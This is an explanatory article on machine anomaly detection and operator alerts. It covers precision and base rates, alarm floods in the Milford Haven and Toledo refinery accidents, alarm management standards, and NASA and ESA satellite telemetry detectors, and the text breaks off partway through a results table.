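# Machine Alerts for Human Operators: Models of Normal Behaviour, Precursor Patterns and Their Limits

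## How machines decide what is abnormal, and why most alerts about rare events are false

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for data that depart from an expected pattern. Hospitals, satellite control centres, refineries, coastguards and public health agencies use it because their instruments and records produce more data than their staff can look at. A computer compares each new reading with a description of what is usual, or with patterns that came before past trouble. If the reading departs far enough from the usual or matches those patterns closely enough, the computer sends a message to a person, who has to work out whether anything is wrong. Control-room engineers and nurses call that message an alarm, while most other people in the field call it an alert.

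There is too much data for people to check by eye. A spacecraft sends down readings on thousands of channels, each tracking a single quantity such as a temperature or a current. A pilot system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked more than 700 channels from one satellite, over a million values a day (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*). England's health surveillance service ran daily checks on more than 12,000 series of counts, such as helpline calls and visits to doctors (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019, *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*). At Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects public health data, three reviewers faced up to five million data points a day (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025, *An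 AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*).

### From stored history to an alert

Smith (2013), in *Anomaly Detection in Vessel Track Data*, reviewed methods from several fields and found that all of them involve building a model of normality that is free of anomalies, then devising a measure of how far a new observation departs from it. A working system also needs several other steps.

A machine detects abnormal readings by comparing new data with a normality model, a description of usual behaviour built from past records. Hundman and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each spacecraft channel to predict the next reading, using a few days of past readings and the commands that controllers had sent. In public health the model is more often a statistical forecast. *Detecting early signals of COVID-19 outbreaks in 2020 in small areas*, an Italian study, predicted weekly counts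 of healthcare use from records going back to 2015. A model trained on a past epidemic at full weight will treat epidemic levels as ordinary, so one of the study's two algorithms gives less weight to outlying past counts.

The system then turns the comparison into an anomaly score, which measures how far the new data depart from the model. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the score starts as the difference between the predicted and actual readings. The engineers smooth it over time because a sudden but normal change, such as a heater switching on, can cause a brief spike in the error. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveys other methods. Some models compress a stretch of data, rebuild it, and use the error in the rebuilt version as the score. This error tends to be large for patterns unlike the training data. Other models measure the data's distance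 from other examples, or their probability under a fitted distribution. The fastest-growing line of research since 2024 uses large language models. Some designs turn the readings into text and prompt the model for a judgement and an explanation.

A threshold is the score above which the system alerts a person. Many systems use a fixed threshold, but Zhong and colleagues warn that this works poorly once conditions shift, because the scores shift too. A threshold that moves with the data handles change better, but *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the system has to recompute it continuously and that random fluctuations in the score can move it. Hundman and colleagues set a moving threshold at μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the recent smoothed errors and z lies between 2.5 and 10. The program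 tries a range of values for z and keeps the one for which removing all errors above the threshold would most reduce the mean and spread of the errors, with a penalty for flagging many readings.

The choice of threshold can change which vessels a watch officer investigates, even when the model and data stay the same. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) tested two threshold rules with one model on one set of ship data. A single threshold for everything flagged 234 anomalies, while separate thresholds for different contexts, such as sailing in a straight line, flagged 292. Only 156 anomalies were flagged under both rules.

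One fault can push many channels over their thresholds at once, so systems often group alerts before showing them. Separate models for each channel help because engineers can group the alerts by subsystem and still trace each one to its source. But grouping can also hide important data. This happened when Delphi tried batching its alerts, usually by type of indicator, because nobody could know in advance which way of batching would be useful. Joshi and colleagues add that alerts about cases and deaths combine very poorly, since cases usually rise first.

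Systems also differ in how they display results to reviewers. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes how English public health teams saw a red, amber or green rating for each local authority during the COVID-19 epidemic. Delphi stopped using alerts. Its threshold system had produced tens of thousands of them a day, and reviewers could not tell a calm day from a badly set threshold, so they browsed the data by hand, guided partly by the news. The replacement ranks the data by anomaly score, and reviewers read down the list until they judge it no longer worth their time. They logged events 54 times as fast as when browsing by hand. That figure is weak evidence about how many real outbreaks they would otherwise have missed, because it measures logging speed and comes from so few reviewers. A ranked list also suits people who review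 data once a day, but an operator who has to act within minutes still needs an alert that interrupts them, which requires a threshold.

Finally, operators can help reduce false alerts by reporting them. If engineers mark several alerts on a spacecraft channel as false, Hundman and colleagues' program can set a minimum score for that channel, close to the highest scores among those false alerts, and discard any alert that scores lower. It will also discard alerts about real faults if they score below the minimum.

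### Fixed limits, learned models and precursor models

The simplest normality model is a limit that a person sets, such as a maximum battery temperature of 40°C, and the system raises an alert when a reading crosses it. An expert has to choose these limits and update them as equipment ages or its use changes. Fixed limits need little computation, and anyone can understand why an alert went off. Hundman and colleagues found that they were still the most widely used method in aerospace in 2018. But they miss any problem that keeps readings within the limits. For example, a battery that normally sits at 15°C could creep up to 35°C without raising an alert.

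A learned normality model would catch the creeping battery, provided the creep was not in the training data. It needs many records of ordinary operation but no examples of failure. This matters for spacecraft, where an example of failure would be an accident (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009, *Anomaly Detection*). Such a model can flag a fault that nobody has imagined, but it measures how unusual something is, not how dangerous it is. A planned but infrequent manoeuvre can score as high as a breakdown, and a breakdown that looks like ordinary operation scores low.

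Normal behaviour is also hard to define. Chandola and colleagues point out that the boundary between normal and abnormal is seldom sharp, and that in many fields normal behaviour keeps changing, so last year's records may describe a system that no longer exists. In the English COVID-19 figures, for example, the counts shifted abruptly when the government changed its testing policy, because of the change in testing itself.

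A precursor is an event or pattern that tends to come before a failure, an accident or an illness. A precursor model, unlike a model of normal behaviour, learns to recognise precursors from past cases with known outcomes. A hospital might train one on the records of patients who developed a dangerous infection and of patients who did not. When this works, the alert identifies a particular danger and gives staff some lead time, which is the time between the alert and the event (or the moment when staff would have noticed anyway). But the model needs many labelled cases, and cases in which the event happened are scarce. It will also tend to miss kinds of trouble that were absent from its training records.

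Training labels can also be unreliable. Lake and colleagues trained programs to sort England's health alarms, using epidemiologists' decisions about each alarm as labels, and acknowledged that these decisions might have been wrong. A model trained on such labels learns to predict what epidemiologists would decide, which is useful but is not the same as detecting outbreaks.

### Kinds of anomaly

Chandola and colleagues distinguish three kinds of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single value that is odd in any context, such as a card payment far larger than anything its owner normally spends. A contextual anomaly is a value that is odd only in its context, such as a temperature of 35°F (about 2°C) in summer, which would be normal in winter. A collective anomaly is a run of values that are each acceptable but make an odd sequence. Their example is a heartbeat trace that dips to a low value, as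 it does in every beat, but stays there too long.

Fixed limits are good at catching point anomalies but miss most other kinds. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes merge contextual and collective anomalies, since both depend on what happens around them in time. Hundman and colleagues merged the two when they collected 105 anomalies from the incident reports of two NASA spacecraft, and 43 fell into the merged group. Even well-chosen limits would, on their own, have missed most of those 43.

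Zhong and colleagues add anomalies that appear only when channels are compared. A pump drawing its usual current is normal, and so is a pipe with no flow, but the two together suggest that something has broken. A system that models each channel separately can classify both readings as normal. No single method detects all these kinds of anomaly. In *MSAD* (2025), a study of how to choose between detection models, the most accurate model varied between data series, even when the anomalies were of the same kind.

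### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of alerts that are true, which doctors call positive predictive value. Recall is the share of real problems that raise an alert, or sensitivity in medicine. The base rate is how common the real problem is among everything the system checks. If the false-alert rate is the share of harmless checks that raise an alert anyway, Bayes' theorem ties the four together:

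precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alert rate)

The top line counts true alerts per check, and the bottom line counts all alerts, true and false.

A system that checks each of a plant's 1,000 channels every minute makes 1.44 million checks a day. If one harmless check in 10,000 raises an alert, the operators get 144 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, investigating them would take one person 24 hours. If a real fault occurs once every ten days, shows up in a single check, and raises an alert 90% of the time, the system produces an average of 0.09 true alerts a day. The base rate is then about 7 in 100 million, and the precision is about 0.06%, or one true alert in 1,600.

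Better recall would barely increase the share of alerts that are true. Even if a system caught every fault, only about one alert in 1,440 would be true. That share depends mainly on the false-alert rate, because the rate applies to so many harmless checks. For even half of the alerts to be true, the false-alert rate would have to fall to about one in 16 million.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument for computer security. Axelsson imagined a small office network with a million log records a day and two attempted break-ins, each touching ten records. If a detector flags every break-in record and one in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are true. If it flags only 70% of the break-in records, that share falls only to 58%. If it flags all of them but also flags one in 1,000 harmless records, the share falls to about 2%.

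Unlike in the plant example, real false alerts come in bunches, because a loose sensor may trip its threshold for minutes on end and trigger alerts from neighbouring sensors too. If the average bunch held 30 alerts, good grouping would reduce the 144 alerts to about five episodes a day. Operators could handle that number, although they would still investigate more than 50 false episodes for every real fault the system caught.

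Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but the system then misses fainter faults because their scores fall below it. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-alert rate a hundredfold and lowers recall to 60%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-alert rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| False alerts a day | 144 | 1.4 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| True alerts | about 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 25 |
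| Real faults missed in 1,000 days | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Operators can now look into every alert, but the system misses four times as many faults. Which setting is better depends on how serious a missed fault is and how much an hour of the operators' time is worth, and the formula includes neither. Some designers instead set the threshold by how often people are willing to be alerted. *Use of Automated Ambulatory-Care Encounter Records for Detection of Acute Illness Clusters* suggests letting health authorities choose this frequency, for example by asking for an alert only when a local count is so high that they would expect it at most once every three months.

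Waiting for more data can also improve precision. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the hypothetical example of an outbreak detector in each of some 3,000 American counties. If each detector gave a false alarm just once in a thousand days, there would still be three false alarms a day across the country. Analysing a week of data at a time would improve the balance between false alarms and missed outbreaks, but it would delay alerts about real outbreaks.

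Records from England's health surveillance show the same trade-off. Its statistical checks raised about 100 alarms a day, and epidemiologists judged that about one in a thousand needed public health action. Lake and colleagues tested several programs on 67,505 of these alarms, 62 of which had led to action. One program flagged 104 alarms for action and was right about 32 of them (31% precision, 52% recall). A stricter program flagged 13 and was right about 11 (85% precision, 18% recall). The first program classified 99.1% of all the alarms correctly, but dismissing every alarm would have scored 99.3%.

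Researchers often report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a fair summary of how well the scores separate the two groups, but it does not depend on the base rate. The plant's system at its lower threshold would have an AUROC of about 0.95 even if its scores below the threshold were random, yet only one in 1,600 of its alerts would be true.

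Published precision can overstate how well a detector will work in service, too. Under a common scoring convention called point adjustment, a detector that flags one moment of a long anomaly gets credit for the whole stretch, and Zhong and colleagues warn that this can make even random scores look competitive. A test can also contain far more anomalies than ordinary service does. Hundman and colleagues called their own test precision "overly optimistic" because the test included only streams with an anomaly within a five-day window.

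Low precision matters because it leads to alert fatigue, in which people respond to alerts more slowly or less often after seeing many false or useless ones. *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (Coletta and Zhou, 2019) describes a severe case at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance platform, where the volume of alerts led practitioners to ignore them altogether on many occasions.

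Over-reliance is the opposite failure: people trust the system so much that they stop checking for what it misses, or accept its errors. Systems that rarely raise alerts encourage this trust. At the plant's higher threshold, a screen with no alerts is correct almost every minute of the year, even though the system misses four faults in ten.

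## Refinery control rooms: the 1994 Milford Haven explosion and the rules that followed

Oil refineries still rely mainly on fixed limits for temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels, and an alarm sounds when one is crossed. The board operators, who run the plant from screens in the control room, then work out what has gone wrong and correct it, or radio a colleague outside to do so. This works when alarms come one at a time, but a serious fault can set off hundreds.

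On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Pumps kept feeding liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. When the vessel filled, the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which normally carries waste gas to a flame. The flare system could not handle so much liquid. A pipe broke, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the resulting cloud exploded early that afternoon.

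In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The UK's safety regulator, the HSE, concluded that the excessive number of alarms had made their response less effective (*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*). The operators also had no display showing an overview of the process. An overview might have exposed the shut valve by showing that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it.

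Besides the alarms, the HSE blamed poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

### Why one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. By the usual convention, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, considers it over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

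The best public record of an alarm flood comes from BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, where a fire killed two workers on 20 September 2022. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, used the control system's log to count 3,712 alarms at one console in the 12 hours around the accident. From about 7 a.m. until the fire at 6:46 p.m., only two ten-minute periods had fewer than ten alarms.

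Most of these alarms had linked causes. Early that morning a pipe broke and forced the shutdown of a unit that treated naphtha, a light, flammable liquid. The distillation tower upstream kept running but had lost its usual outlet, so its pressure stayed above the alarm limit for about eight hours. In the evening a drum beside the tower began to overfill. An operator opened a valve to relieve it, and the naphtha flowed through a second tower into a drum meant for fuel gas, and then into the furnaces. Every vessel along the way had its own alarm limits for level, flow or pressure, so one disturbance set off many alarms in turn.

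A reading that hovers at its limit makes the flood worse, because it sets off a new alarm each time it crosses that limit. Engineers call this chattering. *Advanced Methods for Alarm Monitoring and Alarm Flood Analysis* (Zhou, 2021) gives the usual definition, more than three alarms from the same source within a minute, and cites estimates that chattering accounts for 10% to 60% of all alarms. At Toledo, one alarm sounded 22 times in a minute. In the hour and a quarter before the fire, 203 different alarms sounded a total of 765 times, and six of them accounted for 47% of that total.

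The third reason is how plants add alarms. When each alarm needed its own wiring and a lamp on a panel, engineers had a reason to limit them. In a computerised system an engineer can add one in moments, and Zhou blames the growth in their number on this ease and a lack of proper review. Each limit may be sensible by itself, but nobody has checked what the operator will see when fifty of them trip together.

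The Toledo log also shows how a flood of alarms can delay the response to an important one. The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm went off at 6:10 p.m., and its colour marked it as high priority. About seven minutes later, after 55 alarms had reached the console, the operator radioed for someone to check the drum. "Alarms are still just pouring in," the operator recalled.

### Fewer alarms, and steadier ones

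Reducing alarm floods starts with a review of every alarm, which engineers call rationalisation. They check each alarm against the definition in the International Society of Automation's technical report *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), which says that an alarm signals a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". If the operator has nothing to do, or only has to pass the news to another department, the message belongs on a different screen or in a log.

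The reviewers then rank the alarms that remain. A common guideline is to rank 80% of alarms as low priority, 15% as medium and 5% as high, since a high ranking only helps if few alarms have it. Engineers find this hard to follow. Hills, a student who compared one company's alarms with the industry standards, found that staff gave the high ranking five to six times as often as the standards allow.

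Two settings deal with chattering. A dead band keeps the alarm from clearing, and so from sounding again, until the reading has moved back inside the limit by a set margin. A delay timer holds an alarm back until the reading has stayed beyond the limit for a set time.

Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 80% and overflows at 90%. Readings taken every ten seconds are 79.6, 80.3, 79.8, 80.4, 79.5, 80.2, 79.9 and 80.6. With no dead band or delay, the alarm sounds four times in 70 seconds. With a dead band of two points, it sounds once, at 80.3, and cannot sound again until the level has fallen below 78%. With a 30-second delay, it does not sound at all.

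The dead band can delay later warnings, though not the first alarm. If the operator lowers the level to 78.5% and it then rises again, no new alarm sounds at 80% because the original one never cleared. The next alarm would come from a second, higher limit, if the tank has one. If that limit is 85% and the level rises two percentage points a minute, the alarm sounds two and a half minutes later than a new one at 80% would have.

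A delay timer makes every real alarm late. When the level rises two points a minute, the tank takes five minutes to go from the limit to overflowing, and a 30-second delay leaves the operator four and a half. If a valve sticks open and the level rises 12 points a minute, the tank takes 50 seconds, and the delay leaves 20. Noise can make the alarm later still, because the timer restarts whenever a reading dips below the limit. If the true level rises one point a minute while the readings swing half a point either side of it, the alarm may not sound until a minute after the true level passes 80%.

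So a delay that suits a large tank could be disastrous for other equipment. The CSB quotes industry guidance that when a furnace loses its flame, a hazardous amount of fuel can build up in less than ten seconds.

The CSB concluded that dead bands and delays would have made the Toledo alarm flood more manageable, and that operators could then have stopped the flow of naphtha. These changes would very likely have helped, but it is less certain that operators could have stopped the flow. Even if engineers had completely silenced the six most frequent alarms, about 54 alarms would still have arrived every ten minutes, more than five times the rate that counts as a flood.

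The control system needs to suppress those remaining alarms by plant state, silencing any that mean nothing in the plant's current condition. When a compressor stops, for example, low flow and low pressure downstream are inevitable, and a separate alarm for each adds no information. After the fire, the Toledo refinery's new owner wrote a policy under which a trigger such as a compressor trip silences a group of alarms chosen beforehand. The policy also allows a single common alarm to replace several related ones.

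Start-ups are harder to monitor because readings are expected to be unusual for a while. The pressure difference across a pump is low until the pump gets up to speed, so an alarm with a fixed low limit sounds at every start. Engineers can silence the alarm until the pump is running steadily, but then operators get no warning if the start goes wrong. Zhou used past records to work out how the pressure difference changes during normal starts, and set upper and lower limits that follow that curve. The alarm then stays silent during a normal start but can still sound during an abnormal one. This method adds a small learned model of normal behaviour to a system of fixed limits.

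### Targets, and what plants actually measure

In 1994, a group of oil companies and suppliers that included Texaco formed the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium to improve how plants respond to incidents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), which plant owners and operators set up, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), lists Milford Haven first among accidents that illustrate the consequences of poor alarms. ISA issued its own standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, revised it in 2016 and has since started on a third version. ISA-18.2 also became an international standard, IEC 62682, whose current edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). British inspectors treat the national version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice, according to HSE's *Operator Response within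 Instrumented Safety Functions*.

The numerical targets rest on a judgement of how many alarms a person can analyse and react to, which the consortium's guidelines put at no more than about ten in ten minutes. The targets for normal operation are much lower. A table from the automation supplier Emerson, based largely on EEMUA 191, lists typical targets of one or two alarms per operator every ten minutes and fewer than 288 a day. Under ISA-18.2, a system should also be in flood for less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. After a major upset, EEMUA describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as so excessive that operators will very likely stop using the system. The alarms at Milford Haven arrived at a rate of 250 in ten minutes.

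Plants have often missed these targets by a wide margin. Zhou reproduces an older survey of 39 plants:

| | EEMUA guideline | Oil and gas | Petrochemical | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms an hour | 6 | 36 | 54 | 48 |
| Peak alarms an hour | 60 | 1,320 | 1,080 | 2,100 |
| Alarms standing at any time | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Share ranked high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Toledo is a more worrying case because its ordinary figures were good. In January 2022 the console averaged 4.85 alarms an hour and was in flood 0.18% of the time, which met every target. It averaged 9.46 alarms an hour on the day before the fire and 254.5 on the day of the fire.

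Meeting a monthly average does not prevent a day like that. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a refinery could meet the target even if a single flood lasted most of an operator's shift. The CSB therefore asked ISA to add targets for the length and peak alarm rate of individual floods. It made a similar recommendation to the refinery, which has since adopted EEMUA's guidance for upsets and now tracks any console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The CSB has closed that recommendation.

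### Finding repeated floods in old alarm logs

Control systems store every alarm with its time and source, so engineers can search the logs for past alarm floods. If the same fault always produces much the same series of alarms, software could show the operator one message naming the fault, or recognise the flood from its first few alarms and warn of the rest.

The search is difficult because no two floods are identical. Alarms that go off almost together may appear in a different order, unrelated alarms get mixed in, and similar pumps in different parts of a plant have different labels. Zhou tackled these problems with data from a large industrial facility. Zhou's program first discards pairs of floods that have few alarms in common. It then lines up the two series in each remaining pair, much as biologists line up strands of DNA, and subtracts points for each mismatch and gap. To compare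 different units, it replaces each alarm's label with key words from its description.

The first program matched alarm floods in separate units that had the same cause, such as a power failure or a valve left in an unusual operating mode. A second program looked for sequences of alarms that recurred across many floods, even if alarms close together in time changed order. Three of the sequences it found came from four floods each, and were caused by a power failure, an unusual valve mode and a pump lockout.

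Zhou ran these programs on past data, so the results show that floods repeat and that software can find the repeats, but not that operators respond better with such help. The method also needs events that repeat, and the worst accidents may not. At Toledo, naphtha had overflowed into the same fuel gas drum once before, in 2019. One earlier case is too few for a search like this, although a person could learn from it. The company investigated the 2019 overflow but added no equipment to prevent another.

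Water companies are now trying similar ideas. At Northumbrian Water, in north-east England, each control room operator handles about 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200, according to *Northumbrian Water* by Softwire, the company's software partner. That is more than double the load of 20 years ago, and the team still has two people. Softwire compares this with a recommended maximum of 30 an hour, which is two and a half times the limit in Emerson's table.

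The water regulator's innovation fund has given Northumbrian Water £1.6 million for a project called Smart Alarm Management, which will use machine learning to rank alarms and group them by root cause. The team is also writing alarm guidelines for the water industry, based on those of the oil and gas industry. By November 2026 it had designed the system and planned its development (Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones*), so there are no results yet on whether the system helps operators.

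Southern Water, in the south of England, has a system that learns how each pumping station normally behaves. Smart Water Magazine reports that about 88% of the system's alerts lead staff to a real problem. That is far better precision than most systems achieve, but the figure comes from the supplier's side, and there is no figure for recall, the share of real problems that the system catches.

### Can suppression hide the alarm that matters?

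Silencing so many alarms could eventually hide an important one. This is a reasonable concern, and hospitals that mute alerts share it.

At Toledo, an operator shelved the second tower's two high-level alarms as the tower filled with naphtha. Shelving silences an alarm for a limited time, usually because the operator already knows about it. The alarms then disappeared from the active list, although naphtha was reaching the fuel gas drum through that tower.

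In the other example, seven minutes before the fire, a gas detector near the drum reached 100% of the concentration at which vapour can burn. A horn sounded outside, but no alarm sounded in the control room because the software that managed alarm settings was wrongly keeping that alarm disabled. The reading was on the operators' console, among everything else they had to watch.

The standards restrict who can silence an alarm, when and for how long. Under ISA-18.2 a shelved alarm returns automatically, usually after a set period, and designers can make safety alarms impossible to shelve. EEMUA's guide covers how to authorise suppression and how to display shelved and suppressed alarms. Toledo's new policy permits suppression after a trip only when it cannot lead to a hazardous situation.

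These rules are sensible, but they would have given little protection that evening. The refinery already had a time limit on shelving of up to 12 hours, and the accident happened less than two hours after the operators' last major change to the tower's feed. A rule that suppression must never create a hazard works only if somebody foresees the hazard, and the refinery's safety review had considered the fuel gas drum filling with a water-based solution that does not burn, but not with naphtha. Only a regular check of the alarm settings against the ones engineers had approved would have caught the disabled gas alarm.

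But leaving every alarm on is also unsafe. The alarm that sounded most often in the last 75 minutes at Toledo was for high flow into the fuel gas drum. It pointed almost directly to the source of the naphtha and nobody had silenced it, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The operators closed the valve at 7:04 p.m., 18 minutes after the fire started. On this evidence, the flood of alarms was a greater danger than shelving alarms.

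Some of the most useful changes at Toledo took work away from the operators. The fuel gas drum now drains automatically, and the control system limits how far the naphtha valve can open, so operators no longer have to remember a mechanical or software stop. The company also wrote down the tower pressures at which staff must shut the unit down or put it into a safe holding mode. The CSB found that this procedure, if it had existed in 2022, would have taken the tower out of normal operation before noon, almost seven hours before the fire.

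## Satellite telemetry: NASA's pilot system and the European Space Agency's test data

Satellite engineers also depend on fixed limits, but their main difficulty is detecting faults rather than handling alarm floods. A satellite can run for weeks without a real fault, and when one develops, the readings may never cross a limit. Engineers find many of these faults only by looking through plots of telemetry, the readings a spacecraft radios to the ground.

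NASA had tried to automate this search before. On one Space Shuttle mission, programs that compared telemetry with past data found every anomaly the engineers had identified, but Hundman and colleagues report that the programs also flagged many harmless events. On the Deep Space One probe, a neural network that set new limits covered only ten temperature sensors, because the onboard computer had too little memory and processing power for more.

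### How the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's system worked

In October 2017, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory began piloting a new system on SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. Researchers call the system's method Telemanom, after its published code, and still compare new methods with it. Many later detectors follow the same steps.

The neural network for each channel is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from earlier readings. It forecasts the channel's next value from the last 250 values and a record of which parts of the spacecraft sent or received commands. The commands matter because a jump in temperature is normal just after somebody switches on a heater. However, the record doesn't include what each command was.

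The system works with one value a minute. For each one, the program measures how far the forecast missed:

error = |actual value − forecast value|

It then smooths the errors with a weighted average, so that brief spikes fade. Here α is a number between 0 and 1:

smoothed error now = α × error now + (1 − α) × previous smoothed error

SMAP's data come down in batches of about 70 minutes. The program judges each batch against the last 2,100 smoothed errors, which is 35 hours of data. To set the threshold, μ + zσ, it tries values of z from 2.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5, and keeps the one that gives the highest value of

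(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (n + r²)

Δμ and Δσ are how much the mean and standard deviation fall when the program removes every error above the threshold. Here n is the number of errors removed, and r is the number of separate runs they form.

Suppose that 1,980 of the last 2,000 smoothed errors equal 1. Ten isolated errors equal 4, and another ten, in one unbroken run, equal 10. With z at 2.5, the threshold flags all 20 errors in 11 separate runs, and the formula gives 0.0075. With z at 5, it flags only the unbroken run. This removes less of the spread, but n is now 10 and r is 1, so the formula gives 0.066 and the program selects the higher threshold. Because r is squared, the program tends to select thresholds that flag one sustained problem rather than many scattered errors.

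The program can find a suitable threshold even in ordinary noise, so some of the runs above it mean nothing. A second step, pruning, discards those that barely stand out. The program lists the peak error of each flagged run from highest to lowest, followed by the highest error below the threshold. It then calculates the percentage drop from each number to the next and keeps only the runs that come before the last large drop.

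Hundman and colleagues give an example in which two flagged runs peak at 0.01396 and 0.01072. The highest unflagged error is 0.00994, and the minimum drop is 10%.

(0.01396 − 0.01072) / 0.01396 = 23%

(0.01072 − 0.00994) / 0.01072 = 7%

The 23% drop is large enough for the first run to remain an alert. The second run's peak is followed by a drop of only 7%, to an error the program had already treated as normal, so the program discards that run. It would also discard a real fault that only slightly exceeds the channel's usual noise.

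Each flagged run also gets an anomaly score, which is how far its peak exceeds the threshold relative to the channel's usual errors:

score = (peak error − threshold) / (μ + σ)

The minimum that engineers can set for a troublesome channel applies to this score.

### The 2018 test and the pilot

Hundman and colleagues tested the method on 105 anomalies in 82 channels, taken from incident reports for SMAP and the Mars rover Curiosity. For each channel they trained a network on about two days of data, then ran it on a five-day window that began three days before the main anomaly. They counted an alert as true if it overlapped any part of an anomaly.

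Without pruning, precision was 48.9% and recall 84.8%. With a minimum drop of 13%, precision rose to 87.5% and recall fell to 80.0%. These percentages imply that pruning cut false alerts from 93 to 12 and anomalies caught from 89 to 84. Missing five more real anomalies to avoid 81 false alerts looks like a good trade, although that depends on which anomalies were missed.

The method for choosing the threshold also affected how many anomalies were caught. A common alternative, which assumes that forecast errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), caught only 66.7% of the anomalies with the same forecasts and the same precision of 87.5%. The errors did not follow a normal distribution on any of the channels.

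Recall was 90% for point anomalies but 69% for those that were odd only in context, which fixed limits tend to miss. It was also lower for the Curiosity rover (69%) than for the SMAP satellite (86%). A rover's work varies far more than a satellite's, and some of Curiosity's activities did not appear in the short training period. The test did not include the fixed limits that engineers already used, so it does not measure how many extra faults the new system would have found.

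The researchers called their precision optimistic because every stream in the test contained an anomaly, whereas most channels in service have nothing wrong on most days. The test covered about 496,000 values and produced 12 false alerts, or one for every 41,000 values. The pilot processed over a million values a day, so if quiet channels raised false alerts at the same rate, the engineers would have received about 24 a day. True alerts would have been far rarer, since all the SMAP anomalies in the test came from 28 incident reports, and this is the same base-rate problem as in the plant with 1,000 channels.

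The pilot team therefore tuned the system for higher precision than in the test, and set minimum scores on troublesome channels. By 2018 the system was monitoring more than 700 channels and had found several anomalies that engineers confirmed. False alerts were still a major obstacle to making it a central part of the engineers' work. The engineers already had procedures that worked, and each investigation took time from a busy specialist. Hundman and colleagues found that investigating "even a couple" of false alerts could put them off the system.

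### Planned events that look like faults

The European Space Agency later released a much larger set of test data. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) describe records from three satellites and use two of them for testing. The records cover 14 years for Mission 1 and three and a half years for Mission 2, with more than 700 million readings from each. Detectors have to monitor 58 channels on Mission 1 and 47 on Mission 2.

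The data was hard to label because the agency's own anomaly reports gave approximate times, named only a few of the affected channels, and often left out well-known problems. So machine-learning specialists searched the whole record for suspicious events, and spacecraft engineers helped them decide what each one was. Detection programs found further anomalies that everyone had missed.

Many of the labelled events were rare nominal events rather than faults. These are unusual events in the data that engineers planned or expected, such as manoeuvres, calibrations or commanded resets. Mission 1 has 118 anomalies and 78 rare nominal events, while Mission 2 has 31 and 613.

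This limits how useful a plain anomaly detector can be. A detector that flagged every unusual event on Mission 2 and no ordinary data would raise 644 alerts, and only 31 of them, about one in 21, would concern a real fault. A better forecast or threshold would not help, because the other 613 events really are unusual.

The readings alone may not distinguish a rare nominal event from an anomaly. A reset that an engineer ordered is a rare nominal event, while the same reset without an order is an anomaly. To tell them apart, a detector would need the commands sent to the satellite. The dataset includes these, but there are 3.5 million of them, of 821 types, and only a small fraction relate to any labelled event. A system could also memorise planned events after one or two examples. None of the methods that Kotowski and colleagues tested could explicitly separate planned events from faults,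 so their main results count both as events to detect, and an alert counted as correct may be about a planned manoeuvre.

### Telemanom on the European data

The agency's engineers most wanted a detector to give few false alerts and miss few anomalies. Next they wanted it to identify the correct subsystem and channels, and then to raise only one alert per anomaly. They ranked exact timing below that, since a slightly late alert is usually acceptable to engineers on the ground, though not to an operator whose furnace has lost its flame.

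Kotowski and colleagues count events, as the NASA test did. A detector that flags every moment would have perfect precision under event counting alone, because its single continuous alert overlaps every anomaly and so never counts as false. Kotowski and colleagues therefore multiply precision by the share of normal time that the detector leaves unflagged. This share is zero for a detector that flags everything, so its corrected precision is also zero.

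They then combine corrected precision P and recall R into one number, called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

They adapted Telemanom to the new data and ran it on small groups of channels and on full sets:

| Data | Version | Corrected precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
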